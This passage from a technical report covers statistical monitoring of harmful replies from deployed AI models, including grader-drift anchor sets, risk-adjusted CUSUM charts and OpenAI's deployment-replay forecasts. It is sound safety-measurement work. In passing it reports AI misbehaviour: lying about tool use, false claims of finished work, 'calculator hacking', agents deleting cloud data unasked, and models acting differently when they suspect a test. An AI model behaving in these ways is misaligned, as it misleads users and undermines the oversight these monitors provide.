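
A company that rents its grader from another company may not know when the grader changes. Li's solution is an anchor set, a fixed collection of replies that people have labelled. The current grader repeatedly rescores these replies, and an alarm goes off if its scores move relative to the human labels. A change in the monitored AI model cannot affect the anchor set, so this alarm points to a change in the grader.

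Li's test can run after every new score without accumulating false alarms. It works like a series of fair bets against the assumption that the grader is unchanged. The stake starts at 1 and does not tend to grow if the grader is unchanged, so its chance of ever reaching 10, for example, is at most 10%. A common alternative, repeating an ordinary significance test on recent scores after every observation, gave a false alarm in 75% of the streams where nothing had changed.

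In Li's experiments, each stream had 1,200 items, and any change came at item 300. The system rescored one of 200 anchors after every five items. If the main monitor raised an alarm, the system waited up to 300 more items for an anchor alarm before attributing the main alarm to the AI product.

| Change to the grader | Blamed on the grader (assistant replies) | Blamed on the grader (summaries) |
|---|---|---|
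| New version, slightly more lenient | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Stricter instructions | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |

The other ten summary runs with the lenient grader raised no alarm. The stricter instructions are the harder test, because the main monitor detects only falling scores and a lenient grader cannot trigger it. The anchor checks also have to be frequent enough. In a test with simulated harsher grading, scoring 50 anchors once every 20 items was too slow, and the system wrongly attributed the drop in scores to the product in 48 of 60 runs.

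Li's graders scored quality on a scale from 0 to 1, and most of the average shifts were between 0.02 and 0.23. A rise in false flags from 0.1% to 0.15% is a shift of 0.0005, and a set of 200 safe replies would usually contain no false flags before or after the rise. To detect it, a harm monitor would need a fixed set of about 100,000 replies, where flags would rise from 100 to 150. Grading the set once costs $156 at Li's prices, and people would need to read only the flagged replies. Grading a few hundred confirmed harmful outputs as well would show whether the grader has started to miss more harm.

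An anchor set cannot detect every grading problem. A new AI model may write in a style that the same grader judges less accurately, as happened with Llama-Guard on replies from different models. People then have to label a sample of the new model's replies.

### A CUSUM for the risk model

The risk model can also become inaccurate after a good start. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, present a CUSUM for detecting this. It compares the hypothesis that p is correct with the hypothesis that the true log-odds are

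ln δ + γ·ln(p/(1 − p)).

Here δ multiplies the odds and γ is the calibration slope. The chart adds up evidence in the same way as the risk-adjusted CUSUM of Steiner and colleagues, which is the special case with γ = 1 and δ = R. The choice of γ is new, and it allows a chart to test for predictions that have become too extreme or not extreme enough.

Franck and colleagues tested the chart on a neural network that separates pictures of vehicles from pictures of animals. They trained and recalibrated the network without any pictures of birds or planes. The chart gave no signal during the first 3,500 pictures. Birds and planes then made up half of the pictures, and the chart signalled at the 33rd new picture. Charts set to detect a higher event rate or overly extreme predictions caught the problem, while charts set to detect the opposite changes did not. A company that doesn't know how its risk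 model will fail should therefore run more than one chart, each set to detect a different change.

Detection would be much slower for AI harm, because nearly every outcome is a safe reply, which carries little information. Testing for a change in the slope γ also requires a different δ. With δ = 1 and γ = ½, the alternative hypothesis would give a request with a p of 1 in 100,000 a true risk of 316 in 100,000, which is absurd. The analyst can instead choose δ so that a request with average risk keeps its p. For an average of 3 per 100,000, ln δ is −5.2. The alternative hypothesis then raises the risk of ordinary requests from 1 to 1.7 per 100,000 and lowers the risk of risky ones from 200 to 24. This is roughly what would happen if the classifier behind the prompt risk score stopped separating the two groups well.

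On live traffic, this chart, like any risk-adjusted CUSUM, cannot distinguish a failing risk model from a worse AI model. To monitor the risk model alone, the company can replay new requests to the old AI model and chart the results, provided that the replay matches the reference deployment and the grader is unchanged.

### Recalibration or refitting

After an alarm, Franck and colleagues advise finding the cause before recalibrating the predictions on recent data. For a harm chart, the data used to recalibrate should also come from the reference deployment or from replays of it, so that a deterioration does not become part of the baseline.

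The simplest recalibration adds ln(O/E) to every log-odds. This is a single number, so 100 harmful outputs are enough to estimate it to within about 20%. Adding it corrects an error that is the same at every level of risk, such as a wrong intercept after enriched sampling. Adjusting the slope as well corrects an error that grows or shrinks steadily with p. Refitting re-estimates every coefficient and needs many more harmful outputs, but only refitting can correct the weight of a single topic or language.

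To choose between them, the analyst needs the O/E for each risk band. In the invented example below, the overall O/E is exactly 1, the calibration intercept is 0 and the slope is 1.

| Predicted risk per 100,000 | Requests | E | O | O/E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000,000 | 100 | 125 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 100 | 125 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |
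| All | 11,110,000 | 400 | 400 | 1.00 |

The errors cancel in all three summary measures, so recalibration would change nothing. But harm in the second band could double without exceeding the prediction, and extra traffic in the third band would look like a deterioration. Logistic regression can easily leave errors like these in low predicted probabilities. Fithian and Hastie show that when every p is small, the fit depends mostly on the cases where p is largest, and the estimated log-odds of low-risk cases can be far off. Such errors would add up over a chatbot's millions of ordinary requests.

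The check by band needs many harmful outputs. With 400, the shortfall in the second band is five standard errors. With 30 in the same proportions, that band would have about four where seven or eight were expected, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Errors can also cancel out within a band of predicted risk, for example if p is too low for sexual requests and too high for violent ones. The analyst should therefore calculate O/E by topic, language and product as well. Li found a similar problem in quality monitoring. When quality declined slightly in only one topic, a monitor that combined all topics never detected the decline, while separate monitors for each topic detected it with the same amount of grading.

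## Harm rates measured in deployed systems

How much case-mix adjustment matters in practice depends on how much real harm rates change and why. OpenAI has published some of the most detailed figures. It counted harmful replies in ChatGPT traffic from four successive models and tried to forecast the rates for three of them. The forecasting method, which gives recorded requests to a different model, is also a way to obtain E without predicting p from features.

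### Deployment Simulation

Williams and colleagues call the method Deployment Simulation. It has four steps:

1. Pick random user messages from recent ChatGPT traffic and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Let the new model write the next reply.
3. Grade the reply in 20 categories of harm, using GPT-5 with a fixed prompt for each category. The share of harmful replies is the forecast.
4. After the release, grade a sample of the new model's real replies in the same way and compare.

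Eleven categories cover disallowed content, such as hate or sexual content. Most of the other nine cover ways of misleading the user, such as inventing the results of a web search.

The data come from about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026: 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI removed account identifiers and personal details first. The sample excludes users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It also excludes temporary chats, business accounts, outside developers, the coding product Codex and any conversation with an attached file. The rates therefore describe only part of OpenAI's traffic, and harm rates in the rest could be higher or lower.

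Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind. Williams and colleagues registered them on 6 March 2026. After the release, they improved the replay software and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real results. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in hindsight.

| Harmful replies per 100,000 | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real | Forecast off by | Old rate off by |
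|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 1.5× | 1.4× |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5× | 5.1× |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0× | 1.6× |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× | 3.2× |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6× | 2.2× |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7× | 1.1× |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2× | 1.2× |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0× | 3.2× |
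| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× | 1.2× |

### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues found that replay predicted whether a rate would rise or fall better than OpenAI's usual test, a set of "challenging prompts" that had made earlier models misbehave. They compared the two methods on nine categories of disallowed content in three releases, for a total of 27 changes in rates. Thirteen of the rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and replay got the direction right for 12 of them, while the challenging prompts got 7 right. Across all 27, replay was right for 20 and the challenging prompts for 16.

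The lead of 12 to 7 comes from five cases. Three of them involve extremism, where no model failed the challenging prompts, so the test using those prompts could not predict any change. Only four of the 13 large changes are from GPT-5.4, the release with blind forecasts.

Replay was worse at predicting the rates themselves. It did not beat the simple forecast that every category keeps the previous model's rate. Replay came closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score, a binomial log-likelihood, was slightly worse, and a one-sided test for an advantage gave p = 0.66. Two common categories nearly cancelled each other in this average. Replay correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, but it forecast less than half the real rate of fabricated facts.

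Replay's estimate was closer to the new rate than the old rate was in eight of the 11 categories that changed at least 1.5-fold. This is weaker evidence for replay than it sounds, because the old rate is wrong by at least 1.5-fold in all 11 by definition, and a company can't know before a release which categories will change.

Corrections made after the results were known also weakened the case for replay. The registered analysis gave GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the old rate look like a worse forecast than it was. With that error, the test of replay against the old rates gave p = 0.20. Another correction improved the rate forecasts from the challenging prompts. Replay was still closer than those forecasts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues do not treat this result as confirmed.

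According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast over the three releases was off by a factor of 1.5. The sum of the forecasts matters more for a chart. Over the 11 categories of disallowed content, the GPT-5.4 forecasts add up to 222 harmful replies per 100,000, the old rates to 242 and the real rates to 312. If OpenAI had used the forecasts as E, O/E would have been 1.41, just below the 1.44 at which a CUSUM designed to detect doubled odds begins to climb.

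### Whether the model or the requests changed

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own requests. This gave them three comparisons.

| Comparison | What differs |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 replayed on its own requests, and its real replies | The replay environment |
| GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2's requests, and replayed on its own | The requests |
| GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2's requests, and its real replies | Both |

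The replay environment caused most of the largest errors, including the 21-fold miss on calculator hacking. In a perfect replay environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was replay software that generated replies differently from the live product, a problem they have since fixed. Errors from the replay environment and errors from other sources can have opposite signs and partly cancel, so an accurate forecast doesn't prove that both were small.

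The second comparison measures case mix almost directly, because the model and the environment stay the same and only the conversations differ. The maximum shift of about 2.5-fold is small compared with a 21-fold error, but too large to ignore in a monitoring chart. Some of the shift may be chance, since the rarest categories have few harmful replies. Some may come from the old model, because each recorded conversation includes that model's earlier replies.

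The published rates can also be used to check the nine categories that Williams and colleagues tabulate for every release. They appear to have replayed requests sent to the old model through both the old and new models. The table shows the combined rate for the nine categories per 100,000 replies.

| Release | Old model, replayed | New model, replayed | Change in replay | Change in real traffic |
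|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 167 | 182 | +9% | +20% |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 205 | 141 | −31% | −3% |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 222 | 208 | −6% | +22% |

Each time, the new model did worse in real traffic than in replay on the old requests. The first gap could easily be due to chance, but the other two probably are not, if each replay covered about 200,000 requests. Riskier requests to the new models would produce this pattern. If that is what happened, the GPT-5.4 result is like the one for February in the invented example, when the harm rate rose because of what people asked.

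Two other explanations are plausible. The old conversations contain the old model's refusals, which may lead the new model to refuse too. The replay environment may also have suppressed some of the new models' harmful replies, as it did with calculator hacking. For GPT-5.2, the replayed total of 222 nearly matched the real total of 225, but the environment could still have been less accurate for GPT-5.4.

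In weekly figures for the three earlier models, the median category's harm rate varied more within a deployment than between adjacent deployments, although the largest changes came between models. Chance, as well as edits to the system prompt, may explain part of the variation within deployments, because GPT-5.2's 200,000 conversations cover about seven weeks. If the weekly figures come from those conversations, a category with a rate of 5 per 100,000 would have only one or two harmful replies in a typical week, and its rate could easily triple or fall to zero by chance.

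These weekly changes are therefore weak evidence that case mix varies. A better test would be to run one frozen model on each week's requests. If its harm rate rose and fell with the live rate, the requests would be the cause of the weekly changes.

### Replay as a baseline

The same procedure can supply E for a monitoring chart. The company runs the frozen reference model on today's requests, grades its replies and counts the harmful ones. In the invented example, January's model would give about 70 harmful replies to February's requests and about 15 to March's, so the company would get roughly the right E without a risk model. Replay also adjusts for changes in the requests that no feature captures, such as the spread of a wording that gets harmful replies.

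Unlike a forecast, which runs the new model on old requests, a baseline runs the old model on new ones. OpenAI has published something close to a baseline for coding agents, which carry out programming tasks by running commands and editing files. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, compares GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, after each replayed 54,218 tasks from OpenAI's own staff. An AI monitor flagged seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 73 of the old model's replays and 34 of the new model's. With the old model as the reference, O/E is 0.47 (95% interval about 0.31 to 0.70, if the tasks are independent).

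#### Correcting for an imperfect replay

Because O comes from the live system and E from a replay, any flaw in the replay environment distorts their ratio. The company can estimate this distortion by replaying the reference model on its own old requests. It then calculates

E = replayed harms on the new requests × (real rate ÷ replayed rate on the old requests).

For hate, GPT-5.2's real rate was 17.8 per 100,000 and its replayed rate was 14.3, so the correction factor would be 1.24. But each rate is based on about 30 harmful replies, so the factor has a standard error of about 25% and its true value could well be 1. The correction is more reliable for the total rate than for a rare category. It also assumes that the replay is wrong by the same factor later on.

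In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.5's replayed and real rates differed by a median factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misleading and other misaligned behaviour. Chance could explain most of the gaps for disallowed content, but not several of those for misaligned behaviour. OpenAI therefore replayed the same conversations with both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and compared the results, so that flaws common to both replays would cancel out.

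That comparison is suitable for deciding whether to release a model, but it can't replace monitoring. If a filter failed in the live product, neither replay would contain the failure, so the observed count has to come from live replies.

#### Noise

The count of harmful replies from replay varies by chance. In March, the chatbot gave 30 harmful replies, when the expected number, E, was 15. The excess is 3.9 standard deviations if E is exact, but only 2.2 if E comes from one replay per request, which would give it a standard deviation of about 4.

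The usual CUSUM weights can account for this noise. Suppose the company replays each graded request k times and treats every harmful reply, live or replayed, as one case. If nothing has changed, a harmful reply has probability 1/(1 + k) of being live. If the odds of harm in the live system have risen R-fold and harm is rare, the odds that a harmful reply is live also rise R-fold. The company can therefore use the earlier formula, W = y·ln R − ln(1 + (R − 1)p), with p = 1/(1 + k), y = 1 for a live harmful reply and y = 0 for a replayed one.

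| Replays per request | Weight, live harm (R = 2) | Weight, replayed harm (R = 2) | Average rise per expected harm after a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.288 | −0.405 | 0.17 |
| 4 | +0.511 | −0.182 | 0.29 |
| 9 | +0.598 | −0.095 | 0.34 |
| Exact E | +0.693 | none (the chart subtracts E) | 0.39 |

Evidence that the harm rate has doubled builds up less than half as fast with one replay per request as it does with an exact E, and almost 90% as fast with nine. The extra replays are better spread over different requests, such as those whose live replies nobody graded.

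A feature-based risk model doesn't give an exact E either, because its predictions depend on which harmful outputs are in the reference data. As long as the case mix doesn't change, the resulting error is the same every month and keeps pushing the chart in one direction, whereas the chance error in a replay is new each month and tends to average out. A risk model fitted on 30 harmful outputs is therefore a poor alternative to replay, but one fitted on several hundred would usually give a chart that detects changes sooner.

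#### Cost

Replay at least doubles the work, because every graded live reply needs a second reply and a second grade. At the price Li reports for a strong AI grader, grading a million short replays would cost about $1,560, and the company would also pay to run the old model on a million conversations. OpenAI describes replay as mainly a one-time infrastructure cost, since the same conversations and graders can be reused in every later comparison. A risk model costs very little per request once fitted, but analysts must choose its features, check its calibration and refit it.

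#### Tool use

Replay is hardest when the model acts on the world outside the conversation. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, and rerunning an old agent on live systems could do damage. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model invent the tools' responses. To make the responses realistic, they gave that model the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and read-only access to network services.

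OpenAI tested the simulations by asking a judge model to tell a real continuation from a simulated one. The judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulation ran without the extra information, and 49.5% of the time when it ran with all of it. If the two were indistinguishable, the rate would be about 50%. In later tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, it was about 42%. All these tests used tasks whose files OpenAI could reconstruct, so other tasks may be harder to simulate.

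A model may also behave differently if it suspects a test. In ordinary chats, GPT-5.2 classified replayed conversations as tests about as often as real ones (5.1% and 5.4%), compared with at least 98.9% of conventional evaluations. In the coding replays, OpenAI found reasoning about being tested in 9.6% of GPT-6 Astra's runs and 2.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but in 0.76% of the original traffic, which came from several models. When OpenAI left out the tasks where either model showed such reasoning, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags.

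A model's suspicion that it is being tested may not distort the measurement much. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports that six models behaved less safely in constructed agent tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed the results substantially, whether or not the stated purpose was correct. If an old model guesses the purpose of a replay, E could therefore be too high or too low.

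#### Retired models and changing software

A replay baseline is usable only as long as the company can run the old model with its original system prompt, tools and settings. The figures for older models in OpenAI's system cards come from recent snapshots, which may differ from the versions at launch. This is reasonable for comparing current products, but a baseline for monitoring has to stay the same.

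The replay software and graders also have to stay unchanged. In April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) forecast 56 harassing replies per 100,000 for GPT-5.5. In July, OpenAI forecast 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol but found no significant change in harassment between the two models, so most of the apparent sixfold drop probably comes from changes in measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that it changed the pipeline too much to check its April forecasts fairly.

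A risk model stores the baseline as a list of coefficients, so the baseline can still be used after the AI model is retired. Before retiring an AI model, a company could run it on a large sample of recent requests and fit a risk model to the graded replies. The coefficients would then describe how the old AI model behaves on current types of request, including those it rarely received in service.

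#### Privacy, filters and user history

Replay requires the company to keep the full text of conversations and process it again, whereas with a risk model the company can compute the features when a request arrives and store only those numbers. If some users do not permit replay, the company has to leave them out of both O and E, so the chart does not measure harm to or by those users.

Removing personal details can distort the results. OpenAI suspected that this step made its grader flag fabricated facts where there were none, perhaps more often for one model than for the other.

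The GPT-5.5 replays also covered the model without the filters around it, so OpenAI expected lower harm rates in the real product. A company that compared such a replay with filtered live replies would overestimate E, and its chart could miss a deterioration. The company should either add the original filters to the replay or count harmful live replies before filtering.

De-identified conversations cannot be linked to the same person's earlier ones, so a risk model fitted to them has to leave out user history. Replay requires that history only where the live system uses it, but live systems increasingly do. One of GPT-6 Astra's safeguards combines warning signs from a user's different conversations, and OpenAI trained the model so that it can refuse more readily when a user is flagged as high-risk. A replay without account data would leave out both protections and overstate the harm from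 the users they apply to.

For most companies, the practical choice is to use a risk model for the daily chart and a smaller replay to catch changes that the model's features miss.

### What outsiders can measure

Outside researchers can't see ChatGPT's traffic, so Williams and colleagues tested whether public conversations could be used instead. They took 100,000 conversations from WildChat, recorded in 2023 and 2024, and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply. The resulting rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for replays of recent ChatGPT traffic. Comparing two models' WildChat rates in a category correctly showed which model had less harm 63.9% of the time, versus 50% for guessing.

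For the misleading and other misaligned behaviours, OpenAI's grader normally reads the model's private reasoning, which outsiders can't see. When the grader didn't have this reasoning, the average error in these categories rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that chance could explain.

The results were far worse for behaviour linked to tools and long tasks. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models by adding o3 and GPT-5. In six such categories, including calculator hacking and false claims of finished work, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. A few extreme misses probably account for most of this figure, because the average error was only 3.6-fold across all the misalignment categories, most of which are among these six. WildChat contains little tool use and few long tasks. About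 two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting.

An average error of 2.44-fold is too large for a chart's baseline, but outsiders can still use the same conversations by sending a fixed set of requests from them to a model every month and grading the replies. The case mix then cannot change, so they don't need E. With 100,000 requests and a total harm rate of 200 per 100,000, each monthly rate would have a standard error of about 7% of its value. This would reveal a large deterioration in the model itself, but not one confined to new kinds of request or to filters that only the company's own app uses.

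A fixed set of prompts also allows comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to flag responses it judged misaligned. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented conversations, the two rankings were almost identical (a rank correlation of 0.97). They acknowledge that GPT-5.4 may favour OpenAI's models. They got nearly the same order when they repeated the test with o3, but this does little to rule out the bias because o3 is also an OpenAI model.

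When replies are public, outsiders can count harmful outputs without rerunning requests, as Fontana and colleagues did with Grok's images on X. But without a frozen copy of Grok to run on the same requests, they could not have told whether a later rise in harmful outputs came from changes in the model or in what users requested.

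## A calculated example from risk table to alarm

This invented example shows how predictions lead to an alarm. We know the true risks in it, so we can tell whether each alarm is right, which is rarely clear in a real deployment. Suppose a company sorts its requests into three groups and estimates a single expected harm for each.

| Group | Share of requests | p per 100,000 | Expected harms in 100,000 replies | CUSUM weight, harmful | CUSUM weight, safe |
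|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97% | 10 | 9.7 | +0.693 | −0.0001 |
| Sensitive topic | 2.5% | 400 | 10.0 | +0.689 | −0.0040 |
| High prompt risk score | 0.5% | 4,000 | 20.0 | +0.654 | −0.0392 |
| All | 100% | 39.7 | 39.7 | | |

One request in 200 has a high risk score, and those requests account for half of the expected harm.

The company runs two CUSUMs side by side, both with R = 2 and a control limit of h = 4.5. The adjusted chart uses the p of each request's group. The unadjusted chart uses the average p, 39.7 per 100,000, for every request.

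In the likelihood-ratio formula, every reply lowers the sum by ln(1 + p), and a harmful one also adds ln 2, or 0.693. Over 100,000 replies, the adjusted chart therefore subtracts 9.70 for the ordinary group, 9.98 for the sensitive one and 19.61 for the high-risk one, for a total of 39.29. The 39.7 harmful outputs add 27.52. The average drift, which is how far the sum would move without its floor at zero, is therefore −11.8. The unadjusted chart adds the same 27.52 but subtracts 39.69, so its average drift is −12.2.

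### The false-alarm rate at a limit of 4.5

With this mix, either chart gives a false alarm about once every 900,000 graded replies, or roughly every 360 expected harms. In surgery, the same limit gives one every 7,388 patients, or about every 480 expected deaths. Wittenberg calculated this figure on a grid of up to 80,000 steps and checked it against 100 million simulated runs. It replaces the 9,600 patients, or about 620 expected deaths, that Steiner and colleagues calculated on a coarse grid. With the correction, surgery and rare AI harm are closer in the number of expected harms per false alarm.

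The first false alarm comes after 900,000 replies on average, but it can come much sooner. *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* shows that the time to a false alarm roughly follows an exponential distribution, so the chance of at least one false alarm within n replies is about 1 − e^(−n/900,000). That gives 11% for 100,000 replies and 67% for a million.

A company may prefer to choose the limit by first deciding what chance of a false alarm it will accept over a given number of replies. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (Gomon, Fiocco and colleagues, 2023) describes both ways of choosing a limit, either by fixing the average time between false alarms or by fixing the share of hospitals with unchanged performance that may set off an alarm within, say, five years. The company in the example would need a limit of about 6.8 to keep the chance of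 a false alarm in a million replies down to 10%.

Wang and Xie (2022) show in *Sequential change-point detection* that as the limit h rises, the time between false alarms grows in proportion to e^h, whereas the delay in detecting a real change grows only in proportion to h. Adding 0.69 to the limit doubles the time between false alarms but delays detection of a doubling in the odds by only about 4,700 replies. Raising the limit from 4.5 to 6.8 makes false alarms about ten times rarer and adds about 16,000 replies to the delay.

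### Four cases

In the first case, the share of high-risk requests doubles to 1%, the ordinary share falls to 96.5%, and the model does not change. In the second, the mix stays the same and the odds of harm double for every request. In the third, the odds double while the high-risk share falls to 0.1% and the ordinary share rises to 97.4%. In the fourth, nothing changes, but the risk table was wrong from the start because the true rate in the high-risk group is 6%, not 4%.

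All the figures in this table are averages per 100,000 replies.

| | O | E | O − E | Drift, unadjusted | Drift, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 39.7 | 39.7 | 0 | −12.2 | −11.8 |
| 1. More high-risk requests | 59.7 | 59.7 | 0 | +1.7 | −17.5 |
| 2. Doubled odds | 77.8 | 39.7 | +38.1 | +14.2 | +14.6 |
| 3. Doubled odds, fewer high-risk requests | 47.1 | 23.7 | +23.4 | −7.1 | +9.0 |
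| 4. Wrong risk table | 49.7 | 39.7 | +10.0 | −5.2 | −4.8 |

The next one gives the average number of graded replies before an alarm, for a chart that stands at zero when the case begins.

| | Unadjusted | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 900,000 | 900,000 |
| 1. More high-risk requests | 67,000 | 600,000 |
| 2. Doubled odds | 26,000 | 26,000 |
| 3. Doubled odds, fewer high-risk requests | 250,000 | 42,000 |
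| 4. Wrong risk table | 180,000 | 180,000 |

#### Riskier requests, same model

In the first case, the harm rate rises by half, and the unadjusted chart raises an alarm that leads someone to look for a fault the model doesn't have. On the adjusted chart, E rises with O, and the drift becomes more negative. False alarms still become more frequent, at one in 600,000 replies, because each high-risk request can move the sum further up or down.

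Wittenberg is more pessimistic about adjusted charts and concludes that they can mislead anyone who ignores the patient mix. In one of the article's simulations, the patients become much riskier after the 200th operation while the surgery stays the same, and the adjusted chart raises an alarm at patient 349. In another, the odds of death double while the patients become less risky, and the chart raises no alarm.

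But these are single runs. With the riskier patients, false alarms are an average of 4,342 patients apart by the article's figures, so the chance of one within 149 patients is only about 3%. In the other scenario, the average delay is nearly 300 patients even with a lower limit set for those patients, so a long stretch without an alarm is normal. The runs show how much a chart can vary by chance over a few hundred cases, and they are poor evidence that the adjustment itself fails.

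#### A worse model, same requests

Both charts detect the second case equally fast because the mix has not changed. O is 77.8, slightly less than twice 39.7, because doubling the odds raises the high-risk group's rate from 4% to 7.7% rather than 8%.

Dividing the limit by the drift gives an expected delay of 4.5/14.6 × 100,000, or about 31,000 replies. The true average is closer to 26,000, because the division assumes the sum can fall below zero. The floor prevents that, so a few harmless replies just after the change can't push the sum below zero and delay the alarm further. Wang and Xie also show that zero is the worst starting point, since a chart that is already higher when the change comes needs a smaller rise to reach the limit.

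In those 26,000 replies, the model gives about 20 harmful outputs where 10 were expected, so the observed-minus-expected line rises by 10. But chance alone could easily have taken the line 14 below zero over the previous 500,000 replies, which could hide the rise.

#### A worse model, safer requests

The third case is the most dangerous for a company without risk adjustment. The model's odds of answering any given request harmfully have doubled, but the overall harm rate has risen by only 19%. The unadjusted chart keeps drifting downward and signals only after a chance run of harms, which takes 250,000 replies on average. The adjusted chart compares 47.1 harms with the 23.7 that the old model would have produced from these requests, and it signals after about 42,000 replies.

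The adjusted chart is still slower to raise an alarm than in the second case, because most of the high-risk requests, which had supplied half of the evidence, are gone.

#### An error in the risk table

An error like the one in the fourth case is easy to make. If the company fitted its table on 100,000 replies, only 500 of them were in the high-risk group. At a true rate of 6%, about 30 of those would be harmful, give or take 5. Finding only 20 would be unlucky but quite possible.

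The drift stays negative, so the chart looks normal most of the time, but false alarms come every 180,000 replies instead of every 900,000. The unadjusted chart does no better here because its average comes from the same table. It would have been correct if the company had set that average to the true reference rate of 49.7, so a bad risk table can be worse than none as long as the mix is stable.

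Splitting O/E by group finds the fault. On average, 180,000 replies would give:

| Group | E | O | O/E | Excess in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.5 | 17.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Sensitive topic | 18.0 | 18.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| High prompt risk score | 36.0 | 54.0 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| All | 71.5 | 89.5 | 1.25 | 2.2 |

The whole excess is in one group, where it stands out more clearly than in the total. The total alone would not show where the excess is, because O would be almost the same, at 49.6 per 100,000, if the odds of harm had doubled for sensitive topics only.

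The split does not show when the problem began, so the company has to grade more replies from the reference period. A million of them would contain about 300 harmful outputs in the high-risk group, where the table predicts 200. That excess of seven standard deviations would show that the table was wrong. Raising the group's p to 6% then lowers the adjusted drift to −14.4.

### How many replies to grade

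When harm is rare and the odds rise R-fold, the sum climbs by about R·ln R − R + 1 for each harm expected at the old rate. It therefore reaches the limit after about

h / (R·ln R − R + 1)

expected harms. For R = 2 and h = 4.5, that is 4.5/0.386, or 11.6. Dividing by the harm rate gives the number of replies to grade.

Williams and colleagues measured rates for GPT-5.4 as far apart as 3.7 per 100,000 for self-harm and 110 per 100,000 for sexual content. Each limit in the table gives the same interval between false alarms, about 350 expected harms.

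| Rise in the odds | Limit h | Expected harms before an alarm | Replies at 3.7 per 100,000 | Replies at 110 per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 3.5 | 32 | 870,000 | 29,000 |
| 2-fold | 4.5 | 11.6 | 315,000 | 11,000 |
| 3-fold | 5.4 | 4.2 | 113,000 | 3,800 |

For doubled odds, the floor at zero makes the true average about a sixth shorter. The formula also assumes exact predictions, which the fourth case shows is optimistic.

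OpenAI's sampling suggests that these volumes are realistic for a large company. Williams and colleagues graded about 700,000 GPT-5.4 replies from a two-week window, or 50,000 a day. At that pace, a chart would detect doubled odds in about five hours for sexual content and six days for self-harm. A company that could grade only 1,000 replies a day would need 11 days for sexual content and most of a year for self-harm, and the company would probably have replaced the model by then.

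The two categories need different limits, though. At 50,000 replies a day, a limit of 4.5 gives a false alarm about every six months for self-harm but every six days for sexual content. Raising the limit for sexual content to 7.9 reduces its false alarms to one every six months, and the chart would still detect doubled odds in about nine hours.

#### Grading the risky requests first

A company with a small grading budget can get much more from it by choosing which replies to grade. In the three-group example, after the odds double, a graded high-risk reply raises the sum 365 times as much on average as an ordinary one. If the company grades every reply to a sensitive or high-risk request and one in 20 of the rest, it grades 7,850 replies per 100,000 requests. The drift per 100,000 requests falls only from 14.6 to 11.1. By the simple division, the alarm then comes after about 41,000 requests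 instead of 31,000, but the company has graded only 3,200 replies by that point.

The company doesn't need to correct the chart for this uneven sampling, because whether a request is graded depends only on its group, and the weights already reflect each group's risk. It leaves ungraded requests out of both O and E. However, the sampling makes the chart very slow to detect a deterioration confined to ordinary requests, which account for a quarter of the harm. A company worried about that should grade more ordinary requests, perhaps tracking them on a separate chart.

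### Bursts and late labels

The false-alarm rate depends heavily on the calculation's assumption that replies are independent. Suppose the total number of harmful outputs stays the same, but they come in bursts of three because a user who finds a working trick repeats it twice. Each burst raises the sum by about 2.1, so three bursts close together set off an alarm. False alarms then come roughly every 75,000 replies instead of every 900,000.

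Random sampling removes most of this problem. If the company grades one reply in 20, only about 5% of the bursts in the sample appear more than once. Grading every high-risk reply, as in the scheme above, brings the problem back, so a company that does this needs to limit how many times it counts any one user.

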